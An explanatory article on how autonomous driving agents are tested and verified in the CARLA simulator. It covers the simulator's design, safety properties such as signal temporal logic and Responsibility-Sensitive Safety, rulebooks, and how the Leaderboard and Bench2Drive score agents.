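# Verifying autonomous driving agents in the CARLA simulator

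## What CARLA is and what it means to verify a driving agent

CARLA, short for Car Learning to Act, is an open-source simulator of road traffic in which researchers train and test software that drives a car. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced it in *CARLA* (2017) as a joint project of Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. The software under test, called the driving agent, turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands for a simulated car, called the ego vehicle. Verifying a driving agent means gathering evidence that it meets stated safety requirements, such as stopping for a pedestrian or keeping to its lane. People use the word "verify" for anything from watching an agent finish a set of routes to proving a theorem about its neural network, and these methods support conclusions of very different strength.

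Simulation is useful because tests on public roads are unsafe, costly and hard to repeat, as *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues, 2021) points out. The survey reports that by 2019 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. A simulator can repeat scenes that are too dangerous to stage with a real car, such as a child running into the road. But the survey cautions that a simulated test is only as good as the simulator and the choice of scenes.

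### The simulator's parts

CARLA consists of a server and a client that communicate over a network connection. The server computes the simulated world's physics, moves every vehicle and pedestrian, and renders what each camera would record. Rendering requires a powerful graphics card. The client, usually a Python script, contains the agent and the experimenter's instructions. It sends the server commands to drive, change the weather, add traffic or reset the scene, and receives sensor readings in return.

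The introduction on CARLA's website lists the other main components. Town maps follow OpenDRIVE, a standard format for describing lanes and junctions. The Traffic Manager module drives the surrounding cars, and the ScenarioRunner module supplies routes with traffic situations along them. A recorder can replay a finished simulation exactly, for example with different sensors on the car. The vehicle physics covers wheel friction, suspension and centre of mass, according to Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*.

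Agents can carry cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and satellite positioning. The server also provides information that no real car has: the exact position and outline of every vehicle and pedestrian, the state of every traffic light, and the true depth and object class of every pixel. This information makes automatic grading possible. For example, a log records whether the ego vehicle hit something, so nobody has to judge it from a video.

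Most careful experiments step the simulator synchronously, which means the server computes one fixed slice of simulated time and then waits for the client to request the next. An example configuration in AVstack, a third-party library, uses 20 steps per second. Each step then covers 0.05 seconds, in which a car at the configured top speed of 20 metres per second moves one metre. Because simulated time stops while the agent computes, a network that needs half a second per frame drives as well as one that needs ten milliseconds. On a real road at the same speed, the car with the slower network would travel ten metres before it reacted.

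Synchronous stepping also helps make runs repeatable. *CARLA Environment for OpenEnv*, Hugging Face's test bed in which language models control a CARLA car, uses it for what its documentation calls deterministic evaluation, though repeated runs of the same scene can still end differently.

### Versions in use in 2026

Researchers use two lines of CARLA. The older runs on version 4 of Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, and the newer on version 5. MattRoweEAIF (2024), posting for the CARLA team in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, announced the newer line's first release and expected the two to coexist for the foreseeable future. They have so far, and in September 2025 *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced new features for the Unreal Engine 4.26 line, including a tool that restyles the simulator's output from a text prompt. *CARLA-Air* (2026), a platform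 that simulates drones and cars together, also builds on Unreal Engine 4, while Hugging Face's test bed uses the newer line's 0.10.0 release.

Unreal Engine 5 changes what the camera records and how the car moves. It models reflections and indirect light more accurately and allows far more geometric detail. Its new physics engine, Chaos, simulates suspension more realistically. The rebuilt Town 10 map has cambered roads with potholes and speed bumps, which affect both the vehicle and its sensors. An agent trained on Unreal Engine 4 images therefore receives different pixels in the Unreal Engine 5 version of CARLA, and the same steering command may move the car along a slightly different path. A safety result from one version is weak evidence about the other until someone repeats the test there.

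At its release in December 2024, version 0.10.0 was poorly suited to such a repeat because it had fixed daylight weather and Town 10 was the only numbered town it included. According to its documentation, CARLA 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, again lets users control the weather and covers cities, highways and rural roads. The documentation also explains how to connect complete driving systems, including the open-source Autoware. TIER IV (2026), the company behind Autoware, announced its contribution to that connection in November 2026.

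### From camera frame to steering command

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a camera-driven agent on recordings of human drivers. In each control cycle, the server advances the world by one step and renders a frame from a forward-facing camera. The client passes the agent a colour image of 200 by 88 pixels, the car's speed and a navigation command (follow the lane, go straight, turn left or turn right). One part of the agent's network condenses the image into 512 numbers, and another turns the speed into 128. The network joins the two sets of numbers and feeds them to whichever of its four output branches matches the navigation command. That branch outputs a steering value between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), a throttle value and a brake value. The client sends these to the server, the physics engine moves the car, and the next frame shows the street from the car's new position.

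This is an end-to-end agent, in which one trained network maps sensor data to driving commands or, in other designs, to a planned path. A modular agent divides the work among separate programs. In the same study's modular agent, a vision network labelled each pixel as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other static matter. A rule-based planner with five states, including an emergency stop, then set points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller turned those points into steering and pedal commands. If a modular agent hits a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the vision network had marked the pedestrian, whereas an end-to-end network often has no intermediate output to check.

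A privileged agent reads the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of estimating them from sensor data. If it and a camera-based agent both crash in the same situation, poor perception is not the explanation. But its success does not show that a camera-based agent would also succeed, since the simulator can give it the position of a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from every camera.

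### The 2017 study

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the modular agent and the imitation agent with a third, trained by reinforcement learning. This agent learned by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for speed and progress, with deductions for collisions and leaving its lane. It trained on the equivalent of 12 days of driving, while the imitation agent trained on about 14 hours of human driving.

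The four tasks, from easiest to hardest, were driving straight ahead, making one turn, reaching any destination in town, and doing so among cars and pedestrians. All training took place in Town 1 under four weather conditions. The tests added Town 2, which no agent had encountered, and two new weather conditions. The table gives the percentage of successful drives for the easiest and hardest tasks.

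| Test condition | Straight: modular | Straight: imitation | Straight: reinforcement | Traffic: modular | Traffic: imitation | Traffic: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 98 | 95 | 89 | 77 | 83 | 7 |
| New weather | 100 | 98 | 86 | 89 | 82 | 2 |
| New town | 92 | 97 | 74 | 24 | 38 | 2 |
| New town and new weather | 50 | 80 | 68 | 44 | 42 | 4 |

New weather did little harm, but a new town cut all three agents' success in traffic by more than half. The researchers attribute this to training that included several kinds of weather but only one town. Small differences in the table are not reliable evidence, because the study reports only 25 drives for each combination of task, town and weather set.

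The definition of success here was also lenient. A drive counted if the car reached its goal within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h. Agents could ignore red lights and speed limits, and a collision did not end the drive. A separate log recorded infractions. In the training town, the imitation agent succeeded on 83% of drives in traffic but hit another car once every 3.26 km on average. The modular agent had a slightly lower success rate but averaged 16.4 km between such collisions, so the ranking depends on whether one compares success rates or distance between collisions. Later benchmarks include penalties for infractions in a single driving score.

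These numbers are obsolete as a measure of current ability. Researchers kept using reinforcement learning in CARLA despite its 7% result, and Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 later papers that use it. The study's design is still useful, because testing an agent in a town it has never encountered is still the obvious way to check whether it can drive outside Town 1.

### Closed loop and open loop

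All of those drives were closed-loop tests, in which the agent's actions change what it sees next. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive. At each frame, the agent proposes a command or a path, and the tester measures how far it is from what the recorded driver did. The proposal doesn't affect the rest of the recording. These tests need few resources and no simulator.

Open-loop tests miss how errors accumulate. Suppose an agent steers so that the car points one degree to the left of its lane. In the open-loop test this is an error of only one degree on every frame, because each frame was recorded from the human driver's position. In closed loop nothing corrects the car's position, so at 10 metres per second it drifts 17 centimetres to the left every second. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane of 3.5 metres, has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so after five seconds it is over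 the line and perhaps in front of a truck. The problem gets worse as the car drifts, because the camera now shows the street from positions the human driver never occupied, and the network was not trained on those views. To make the agent more robust to such errors, Dosovitskiy and colleagues added noise while recording their human drivers.

NVIDIA now considers open-loop evaluation insufficient for its driving models that reason in words. The company has an interest in that view because it publishes its own closed-loop simulator, but the drift argument supports the same conclusion for any agent that steers.

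### Scenarios and the operational design domain

A scenario describes a traffic situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van parked at the right-hand kerb as the ego vehicle approaches. This description doesn't specify the car's speed, how far away it is when the pedestrian appears, how quickly the pedestrian walks, or whether it is raining. A concrete scenario fixes every such parameter, and the simulator can run only concrete scenarios. Scenic, a programming language for scenarios that CARLA supports, lets the author give probabilities in place of fixed values, so that, as MattRoweEAIF notes, one definition yields many instances.

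The values determine whether the test is fair. Suppose the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car stops in about 9 metres from 30 km/h but needs about 21 metres from 50 km/h, so at the higher speed no agent with that reaction time and those brakes could stop before reaching the pedestrian.

Whether the drive at 50 km/h should count against the agent depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic the driving system is meant for. If the ODD is dry city streets by day at up to 30 km/h, the faster drive lies outside it. The ODD matters most for vehicles without a human fallback. Kaur and colleagues summarise Level 4 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale as driving under limited conditions with no driver intervention, and give local driverless taxis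 as the example. The ODD specifies those conditions. Narrowing it makes it easier to show that the vehicle is safe, but also makes the vehicle less useful.

### Testing, falsification, estimation and proof

Four activities go by the name of verification, and the van scenario shows how far each can take a conclusion.

Testing means running chosen concrete scenarios and checking the outcome. If the agent stops in all 50 scenarios, this shows only that it stops in those 50. Inferring that it would also stop with the pedestrian half a metre closer assumes that a small change in the scene causes only a small change in the agent's behaviour, which is not always true of neural networks.

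In falsification, a search program instead varies the distance, speeds and weather to try to find a combination in which the car hits the pedestrian. One collision inside the ODD refutes the claim that the agent always stops, and gives engineers a concrete scenario to study. A search that finds no collision is much harder to interpret, because it may mean that the agent is good or only that the search was poor.

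Statistical estimation measures how often the agent fails. The tester draws concrete scenarios at random from a stated distribution and counts the failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 such runs, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1%. This result requires independent runs and holds only for the chosen distribution, so it doesn't apply to a street where pedestrians step out later than in that distribution.

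Formal verification proves that no input in a given set makes the agent violate a given property. For example, the set could contain every image that differs from one frame with a visible pedestrian by at most two brightness levels in any colour value. For an image of 200 by 88 pixels, the number of such variants has about 36,900 digits, far too many to test. Techniques such as bound propagation can cover them all by computing an interval that must contain the network's output for every image in the set. The proof applies only to the network's response to variants of that one frame, while whether the car stops in time also depends on the brakes, the road and all the frames that follow. The property must also be expressed mathematically, so "stops for pedestrians" has to be replaced by something like "the brake value is at least 0.5".

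## The safety properties that are checked

Any test or proof needs a definition of safe driving, and the simplest one in use is a list of events that must not happen. CARLA's public benchmark, the Leaderboard, uses such a list. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, it penalises collisions, running a red light or stop sign, driving off the road, and failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. It also penalises driving much slower than surrounding traffic, so an agent can't score well by driving very slowly.

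### Events that CARLA detects

The ScenarioRunner module checks for these events in the simulator's true state while the car drives. The table also includes the lane-marking sensor, although the Leaderboard has no penalty for crossing a marking.

| Event | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The ego vehicle touches a pedestrian, a vehicle or a fixed object | Near misses, and who caused the contact |
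| Road departure | The car drives outside the lanes where it may drive | Whether the pavement was empty or crowded |
| Lane-marking crossing | The area between the wheels crosses a marking in the map file | Bodywork that overhangs the line, and whether the lane change was safe |
| Red light | The car crosses its stop line while the signal is red | A late, fast entry on amber |
| Stop sign | The car leaves the sign's area without having almost halted there | Pulling out in front of traffic after the stop |
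| Failure to yield | The car holds up an emergency vehicle | Forcing any other driver to brake |
| Blocked vehicle | The agent takes no action for 180 simulated seconds | Whether the car had a good reason to wait |

The collision sensor records the time, the other object and the impulse of the impact, according to CARLA's *Sensors reference*. The server creates stand-in objects for buildings and bushes so that the log shows what the car hit. The sensor produces one event per frame of contact. At 20 steps per second, two cars that scrape along each other for half a second can generate ten events, which the test program has to merge into one collision.

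The lane-marking sensor uses the OpenDRIVE map file rather than the painted road, so where the two disagree, it can report that the car crossed a line that is invisible in the simulated street. CARLA later added checks to ScenarioRunner for yielding, minimum speed and scenario timeouts. The yielding check covers only emergency vehicles, so an agent that forces a cyclist to brake at a junction commits no infraction as long as they don't collide.

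That gap matters because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. A car that passes 10 centimetres from a pedestrian gets the same clean record as one that passes two metres away. CARLA's obstacle detector helps a little by sweeping a capsule-shaped volume ahead of the car and reporting anything inside it. But by default the volume reaches only 5 metres and has a radius of half a metre, so the detector doesn't register a cyclist beside the car.

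*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) instead used a distance rule in CARLA, which required the centre of the ego vehicle to stay at least 5 metres from the centre of every other vehicle. This works well for cars in the same lane, since two cars 4.5 metres long with their centres 5 metres apart have half a metre between their bumpers. But cars side by side in lanes 3.5 metres wide have their centres only 3.5 metres apart, so ordinary overtaking breaks the rule, and a search that uses it will count some acceptable driving as failures.

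Testers can add their own pass/fail criteria to a scenario. In OpenSCENARIO 1.0, a standard format for describing traffic situations, they write these criteria as stop triggers, according to CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support*.

### Signal temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events, which a simple distance limit can't express. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for such rules. A signal is a quantity recorded over time, such as the distance d from the ego vehicle to the nearest pedestrian. A condition compares it with a number, as in d > 2 metres. Three operators then add time:

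- "Always" requires the condition to hold at every moment of a stated interval.
- "Eventually" requires it to hold at least once in the interval.
- "Until" requires one condition to hold from the start until a second becomes true, which must happen within the interval.

A recorded drive either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, and the robustness value measures by how much. The value is positive if the drive satisfies the formula, negative if the drive violates it, and zero at the borderline. For a single condition such as d > 2, the robustness value is the margin, d − 2. For "always", it is the smallest margin in the interval, because a violation at any moment breaks the rule. For "eventually", it is the largest.

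Suppose the rule is "always keep more than 2 metres from the pedestrian" and the log contains distances of 8, 5, 3, 2.4 and 4 metres. The margins are 6, 3, 1, 0.4 and 2 metres, and the robustness value is the smallest of these, 0.4 metres. If the fourth distance had been 1.7 metres, the value would have been −0.3 metres. Falsification tools use this value to steer their search towards worse drives. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses it to predict a violation while the car is still driving.

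A value of 0.4 describes only the worst recorded moment. A car that stays 2.4 metres from a pedestrian for a whole minute gets the same value as one that comes that close for an instant. The true minimum can also fall between two recorded steps. With 20 steps per second and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the distance changes by half a metre between steps, which is more than the 0.4-metre margin.

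### Turning a stop sign into a formula

Consider the rule "stop at a stop sign before entering the junction". Let s be the distance in metres from the front bumper to the stop line, and v the car's speed in metres per second. One possible translation is:

(s > 0) until, within 60 seconds, (v < 0.1 and 0 < s < 2)

The formula requires the car to stay behind the line until it has slowed to less than 0.1 metres per second within 2 metres of the line, which must happen within a minute. The rule doesn't give any of these numbers, so whoever writes the formula has to choose them.

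The speed threshold determines what counts as stopping. A threshold of exactly zero could fail a stationary car because of tiny movements in the physics engine, while 0.5 metres per second would allow a rolling stop. Because the car must stop inside the 2-metre zone, the second car in a queue, which first halts several metres behind the line, has to halt again when it reaches the front. With an 8-metre zone, the first halt would be enough.

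Because of the time limit, a car stuck for two minutes behind a broken-down truck violates the formula even though it has not run the sign. A weaker version of "until", which doesn't require the car to ever stop, avoids this. The formula also doesn't specify how long the car must stop, so stopping for a single simulation step is enough. A car that stops correctly and then pulls out in front of a cyclist still satisfies the formula, because giving way has to be checked with a second formula.

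The robustness value can grade a rolling stop. For "until", the calculation considers each moment that might count as the stop, takes the smallest margin needed up to that moment, and keeps the best result. If a car's lowest speed is 0.4 metres per second, one metre before the line, the result is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. But the calculation mixes units, treating 0.3 metres per second too fast as equal to 0.3 metres outside the stopping zone. To avoid this, the tester has to rescale each margin, for example by dividing it by the largest error worth distinguishing, and the choice of scale affects which drive ranks as worst.

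### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A fixed minimum distance does not account for speed. Two metres is plenty in a car park but far too little behind another car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses the speeds of both vehicles to calculate the safe distance between them. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed RSS in 2017. According to Intel's *Overview*, RSS mathematically defines a dangerous situation, the proper response to one, and blame.

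For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the smallest safe gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. After that, b is the minimum braking the rear car applies, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

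The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can and the driver behind accelerates before noticing. For example, both cars might be travelling at 15 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second. The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s².

1. During the response time, the follower covers 15 + 1.5 = 16.5 metres and reaches 18 metres per second.
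2. It then needs 18² / 8 = 40.5 metres to stop.
3. The leader stops in 15² / 16, or about 14.1 metres.
4. The safe gap is 16.5 + 40.5 − 14.1, or about 42.9 metres.

A smaller gap is not in itself a violation by the follower, since another car may have just cut in. RSS requires the follower to respond properly, which here means braking at 4 m/s² or more once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again. A similar calculation gives the safe sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS therefore does not treat cars side by side in adjacent lanes as in danger merely because neither is ahead, whereas the 5-metre rule does.

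#### The RSS module in CARLA

CARLA connects to Intel's open-source RSS library through two components. RssSensor checks the ego vehicle against each nearby road user and calculates limits on its acceleration. RssRestrictor can then change the agent's throttle, brake and steering to respect those limits. Intel's *FAQ* labels them a "Checker" and an optional "Doer". A test with RssRestrictor on evaluates the agent together with a safety filter, so it gives little evidence about the agent alone.

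The module is off by default, and users have to compile it themselves on Linux. They can set different RSS values for the ego vehicle, other vehicles and pedestrians. CARLA's *RSS Sensor* describes a version that covers vehicles but not pedestrians, while CARLA's *RSS* describes a newer version that covers both. RssSensor also needs the ego vehicle's route. If the user doesn't supply one, it picks one at random, so at a junction it may check the car against traffic on a road the agent never takes.

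The restrictor can't guarantee the response that RSS requires. It can press the brake pedal, but the resulting deceleration depends on the vehicle's mass and brakes. To stop sideways movement, it steers back towards the direction of the lane, a method the developers describe in CARLA's source code as "only a very rough solution". If a collision happens while the restrictor is on, the cause may therefore be this control code, even if the RSS calculation was correct.

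#### Objections to its assumptions

A common objection is that the safety guarantee fails if the constants are wrong. Suppose the follower in the example keeps a gap of exactly 42.9 metres but can brake at only 3 m/s² because the road is wet, while the leader can still brake at 8 m/s². The follower then hits the stationary leader at 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors reply that regulators should set the constants and can choose different ones for wet or icy roads, but the car still has to recognise that the road is slippery.

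Others object that cautious constants make driving impractical. At 15 metres per second, 42.9 metres is a gap of nearly three seconds, and in dense traffic other drivers will move into it. The inventors answer that an automated car can react faster and brake more effectively than a typical human. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 16.5 metres. This answer holds only if the car achieves those values, with the response time including the time its camera network needs to detect the car ahead.

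RSS also assumes that other road users stay within limits. If the car ahead hits a wall, it stops faster than any brakes could stop it, and a car boxed in on all sides may have no way to avoid a crash. The inventors hold that no car can be absolutely safe in traffic, so the aim should be a car that never causes a crash.

Perception is a bigger problem for camera-based agents. Shalev-Shwartz et al. treat sensing errors separately from driving decisions and propose statistical limits on how often they occur. CARLA separates the two completely, because RssSensor reads the simulator's true data instead of the agent's sensors. If a camera-based agent overlooks a stopped lorry, RssSensor can correctly report the unsafe gap while the agent drives into the lorry. RSS is useful for grading such a drive, but turning on the restrictor makes the agent partly privileged, because the simulator's true data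 then affects how it drives.

### Rulebooks and ScenicRules

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule. In one real incident, a scooter rider fell from the bicycle lane into the path of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. A single score for the drive has to weigh the avoided collision against the lane departure, whereas a rulebook ranks the rules.

A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority that need not rank every pair. If one drive breaks only the rule on clearance to the left and another breaks only the rule on clearance to the right, the rulebook may not rank either drive as worse. Viswanadha and colleagues then keep both results.

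*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on this idea. Its 19 rules are divided into seven groups, with safety-critical rules at the top of the default ranking and progress and passenger comfort at the bottom. Users can reorder the groups, for example so that an ambulance on duty may drive against the traffic to make progress.

Each rule has a violation score that is positive when the car breaks the rule, whereas a robustness value would be negative. The collision score depends on the kinetic energy involved, so a touch at walking pace counts for less than a crash at full speed. The score for leaving the road is based on the area of the car that lies outside it. That area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so the researchers added the squared distance from the road.

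A separate number, the error value, summarises which rules a drive broke. Each broken rule adds 2^m, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. In the researchers' example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, and a drive with a collision and too little clearance on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9. Breaking all three lower rules without a collision scores 6. Because the weights are powers of two, breaking one rule always adds more than breaking every rule below it. The violation scores measure how badly the car broke each rule, which the error value doesn't reflect.

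To test whether the ranking matches human judgement, the researchers used an existing dataset of 92 traffic situations in which people had compared pairs of possible drives. The rulebook agreed with the majority on 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a standard machine-learning model trained on such comparisons, reached 82.3%. Individual people agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so the rulebook came close to a typical person on this dataset. The researchers could not test the rules about progress and comfort with this data.

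Adjusting the ranking for each situation raised agreement to about 86%. The researchers appear to have measured this on the same answers they used to choose the rankings, so the gain may not carry over to new situations.

ScenicRules ran all its driving experiments in the MetaDrive simulator rather than CARLA. It tested a rule-based planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning in 227 scenarios, 27 of them based on collision reports from California, and varied each scenario's parameters 30 times. The agents broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent and type of scenario. Passing slightly too close to another car counted as breaking a rule, so these figures are not crash rates. The scenarios are written in Scenic and could be adapted for CARLA, but the results don't show how CARLA's camera-based agents would perform.

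### Fault, comfort and the law

A collision log records which two parties collided but not who was at fault. In one scenario in CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios*, another vehicle runs a red light and the ego vehicle has to stop despite having a green light. An agent that drives on and crashes fails the test, even though it obeyed the signal. That is fair only if an attentive driver could have seen the other car in time.

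Waymo uses that question as a standard. In the tests Kusano (2022) describes, other road users create an emergency, and Waymo judges its system against a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that existing scenario-based studies often lack a principled way to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, and they propose benchmarks that do so. Without this distinction, a tool that searches for crashes can fill its results with cases in which a pedestrian appears too late for any car to stop.

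Fault also affected the human judgements in ScenicRules. In one situation, several pedestrians walked up close to the ego vehicle. The default rulebook ranked swerving to keep more distance above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules should distinguish violations by the ego vehicle from violations that others cause, which their current rules don't do.

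The Leaderboard's infractions do not cover comfort. An agent is not penalized for braking sharply at shadows, although this would be unpleasant for passengers and a driver behind might hit the car. ScenicRules measures forward and sideways acceleration as well as jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, but ranks them last by default.

It is harder to check whether a formula matches the law, because traffic law uses words such as "safe" and "reasonable" and allows exceptions. ScenicRules has a speed-limit rule but none for red lights or stop signs, so an agent could satisfy all 19 rules and still drive illegally. Even a simple requirement such as keeping to the correct side of the road can be interpreted in several ways. The benchmark normally requires the whole car to be on the correct side. When the researchers required this only of the car's centre, the rulebook's ranking of drives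 changed in 69 cases, and its agreement with people fell from 81% to 79%.

Each benchmark currently has its own pass-fail thresholds. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of ADS* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) describes a proposal by the British developer FiveAI for a "Digital Highway Code", a published set of criteria for deciding whether a vehicle has passed a test. Developers and regulators could then debate the thresholds in one shared document.

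## Evidence from standard benchmark routes

Most claims about how well an agent drives in CARLA are based on its score on a fixed set of routes. Most of these scores come from two benchmarks. The CARLA team's Leaderboard uses routes that are kilometres long, while Bench2Drive, created by a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses routes of about 150 metres. One current agent scores 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive but less than 4 on long routes in a town it has not seen before. Interpreting either score requires knowing how it is calculated.

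### How the Leaderboard tests an agent

A team submits its agent, and the organisers run it on a cloud server over test routes that the team never sees. CARLA currently allows each team 20 submissions a month. The routes cover freeways, cities, residential districts and countryside, by day and night and in rain and fog. For each route, the agent receives a list of points with commands such as "turn left" or "change lane right". Neighbouring points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the agent has to find the lane itself.

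In the SENSORS track, an agent may use up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, plus satellite positioning, a speedometer and a unit that measures acceleration and rotation. The MAP track adds the town's OpenDRIVE map. Teams may not use privileged information in either track, and the organizers ban those that do. To enter either track, an agent must reach a minimum score on an easy qualifying route while using fewer sensors.

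The traffic situations along the routes come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's pre-crash typology. Examples in CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* include a parked car whose door opens into the lane, an oncoming vehicle that cuts a bend, and a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle. Such situations are far more frequent on the routes than in ordinary driving. The validation routes in Town 13 average 12.4 km and contain roughly 100 of them each, or about one every 124 metres, according to *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025).

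A route continues after a collision. The Leaderboard stops a route early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it, if the agent stays blocked, or if the simulation takes too long. It also stops the route if the agent's code fails or the client and server lose contact for 60 seconds. Some situations could trap the car indefinitely, so after four minutes the Leaderboard releases it and records a penalty.

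### The driving score in versions 2.0 and 2.1

The driving score for one route is R × P. R is the percentage of the route that the agent completed, and P is an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The two versions calculate P differently:

- Version 2.0: P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …
- Version 2.1: P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of infractions of each type, p is that type's multiplier in 2.0, and c is its coefficient in 2.1. A severe infraction has a low multiplier and a high coefficient. The multipliers come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*.

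| Infraction | Multiplier in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
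| Driving too slowly (worst case, per quarter of the route) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Distance driven off the road earns no points in version 2.0 or version 2.1. The first infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both, but the scores differ more as infractions accumulate. After ten vehicle collisions, P is 0.006 in version 2.0 and 0.125 in version 2.1.

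Version 2.0 of the Leaderboard arrived with the 2023 competition. *CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge 2023, online event and announcements* (MattRoweEAIF, 2023) described the competition as having new regions, routes and traffic scenarios. Version 2.0 kept version 1.0's product formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* has the same multipliers as version 2.0 for collisions, red lights and stop signs, but no penalties for slow driving, scenario timeouts or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle.

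### Why the formula changed in March 2025

Under the product formula, an agent could raise its score by stopping before the end of a route, for example if it hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route.

| Share of the route completed | Vehicle collisions | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 30% | 3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
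| 100% | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

In version 2.0, the score peaks after 20% of the route. Each further 10% adds less to the score through completion than the next collision subtracts, so an agent that stops at 20% scores twelve times as much as one that drives to the end.

According to CARLA, competitors noticed this and began to look for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route, which led to the new formula in March 2025. CARLA left the routes and scenarios unchanged but advises against comparing scores between the versions, since scores are generally higher in version 2.1.

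The new formula removes the benefit of stopping early when infractions arrive at a steady rate, as in the table. The CARLA team expects the formula to make early stopping useless, but an agent with no infractions so far can still gain by stopping. If it stops after 60% of the route, it scores 60, whereas finishing with one vehicle collision would score 58.8. To exploit this, the agent would have to predict the collision, so the incentive to stop is much weaker than before.

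### Why Bench2Drive uses short routes

Nearly all agents scored close to zero on long routes under the product formula, which made them hard to compare. *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) reported that the winner of the 2024 competition's SENSORS track scored 6.9 out of 100, which was 23% ahead of the nearest competitor but little more than one point higher.

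Chance events also had a large effect on scores. In *Bench2Drive*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that completes 90% of a route on each of three attempts. It scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two. To reduce this variation, they replaced the long routes with 220 short ones, each built around a single traffic situation. The routes cover 44 types of situation, with five routes for each in different towns and weather.

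Bench2Drive also supplies a common training set of two million labelled frames, collected from the driving of a privileged agent called Think2Drive. Earlier researchers usually collected their own data, so a higher score could reflect better data rather than a better network. Teams may still use other data, and several of the strongest agents do.

Bench2Drive reports a driving score and a success rate, the share of routes that the agent completes in time without any infraction. Its driving score uses the product formula from version 2.0, as *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still does. But *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Bench2Drive differs by leaving the penalty for slow driving out of the driving score and reporting speed separately.

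The first results supported the case for closed-loop tests. In the open-loop comparison, UniAD, an agent with six cameras, planned paths that deviated from the recorded ones by 0.73 metres on average, compared with 1.01 metres for another agent, DriveAdapter. But DriveAdapter succeeded on 30.7% of the closed-loop routes and UniAD on only 9.5%. No agent in that first comparison had a driving score above 43.

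### The main agents and their scores

Six agents appear in many current studies. The descriptions here follow *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), except for TFv6, which Nguyen and colleagues developed.

- **TransFuser++**, also called TF++ or TFv5, combines camera images and lidar in one network to plan a path and recognise objects.
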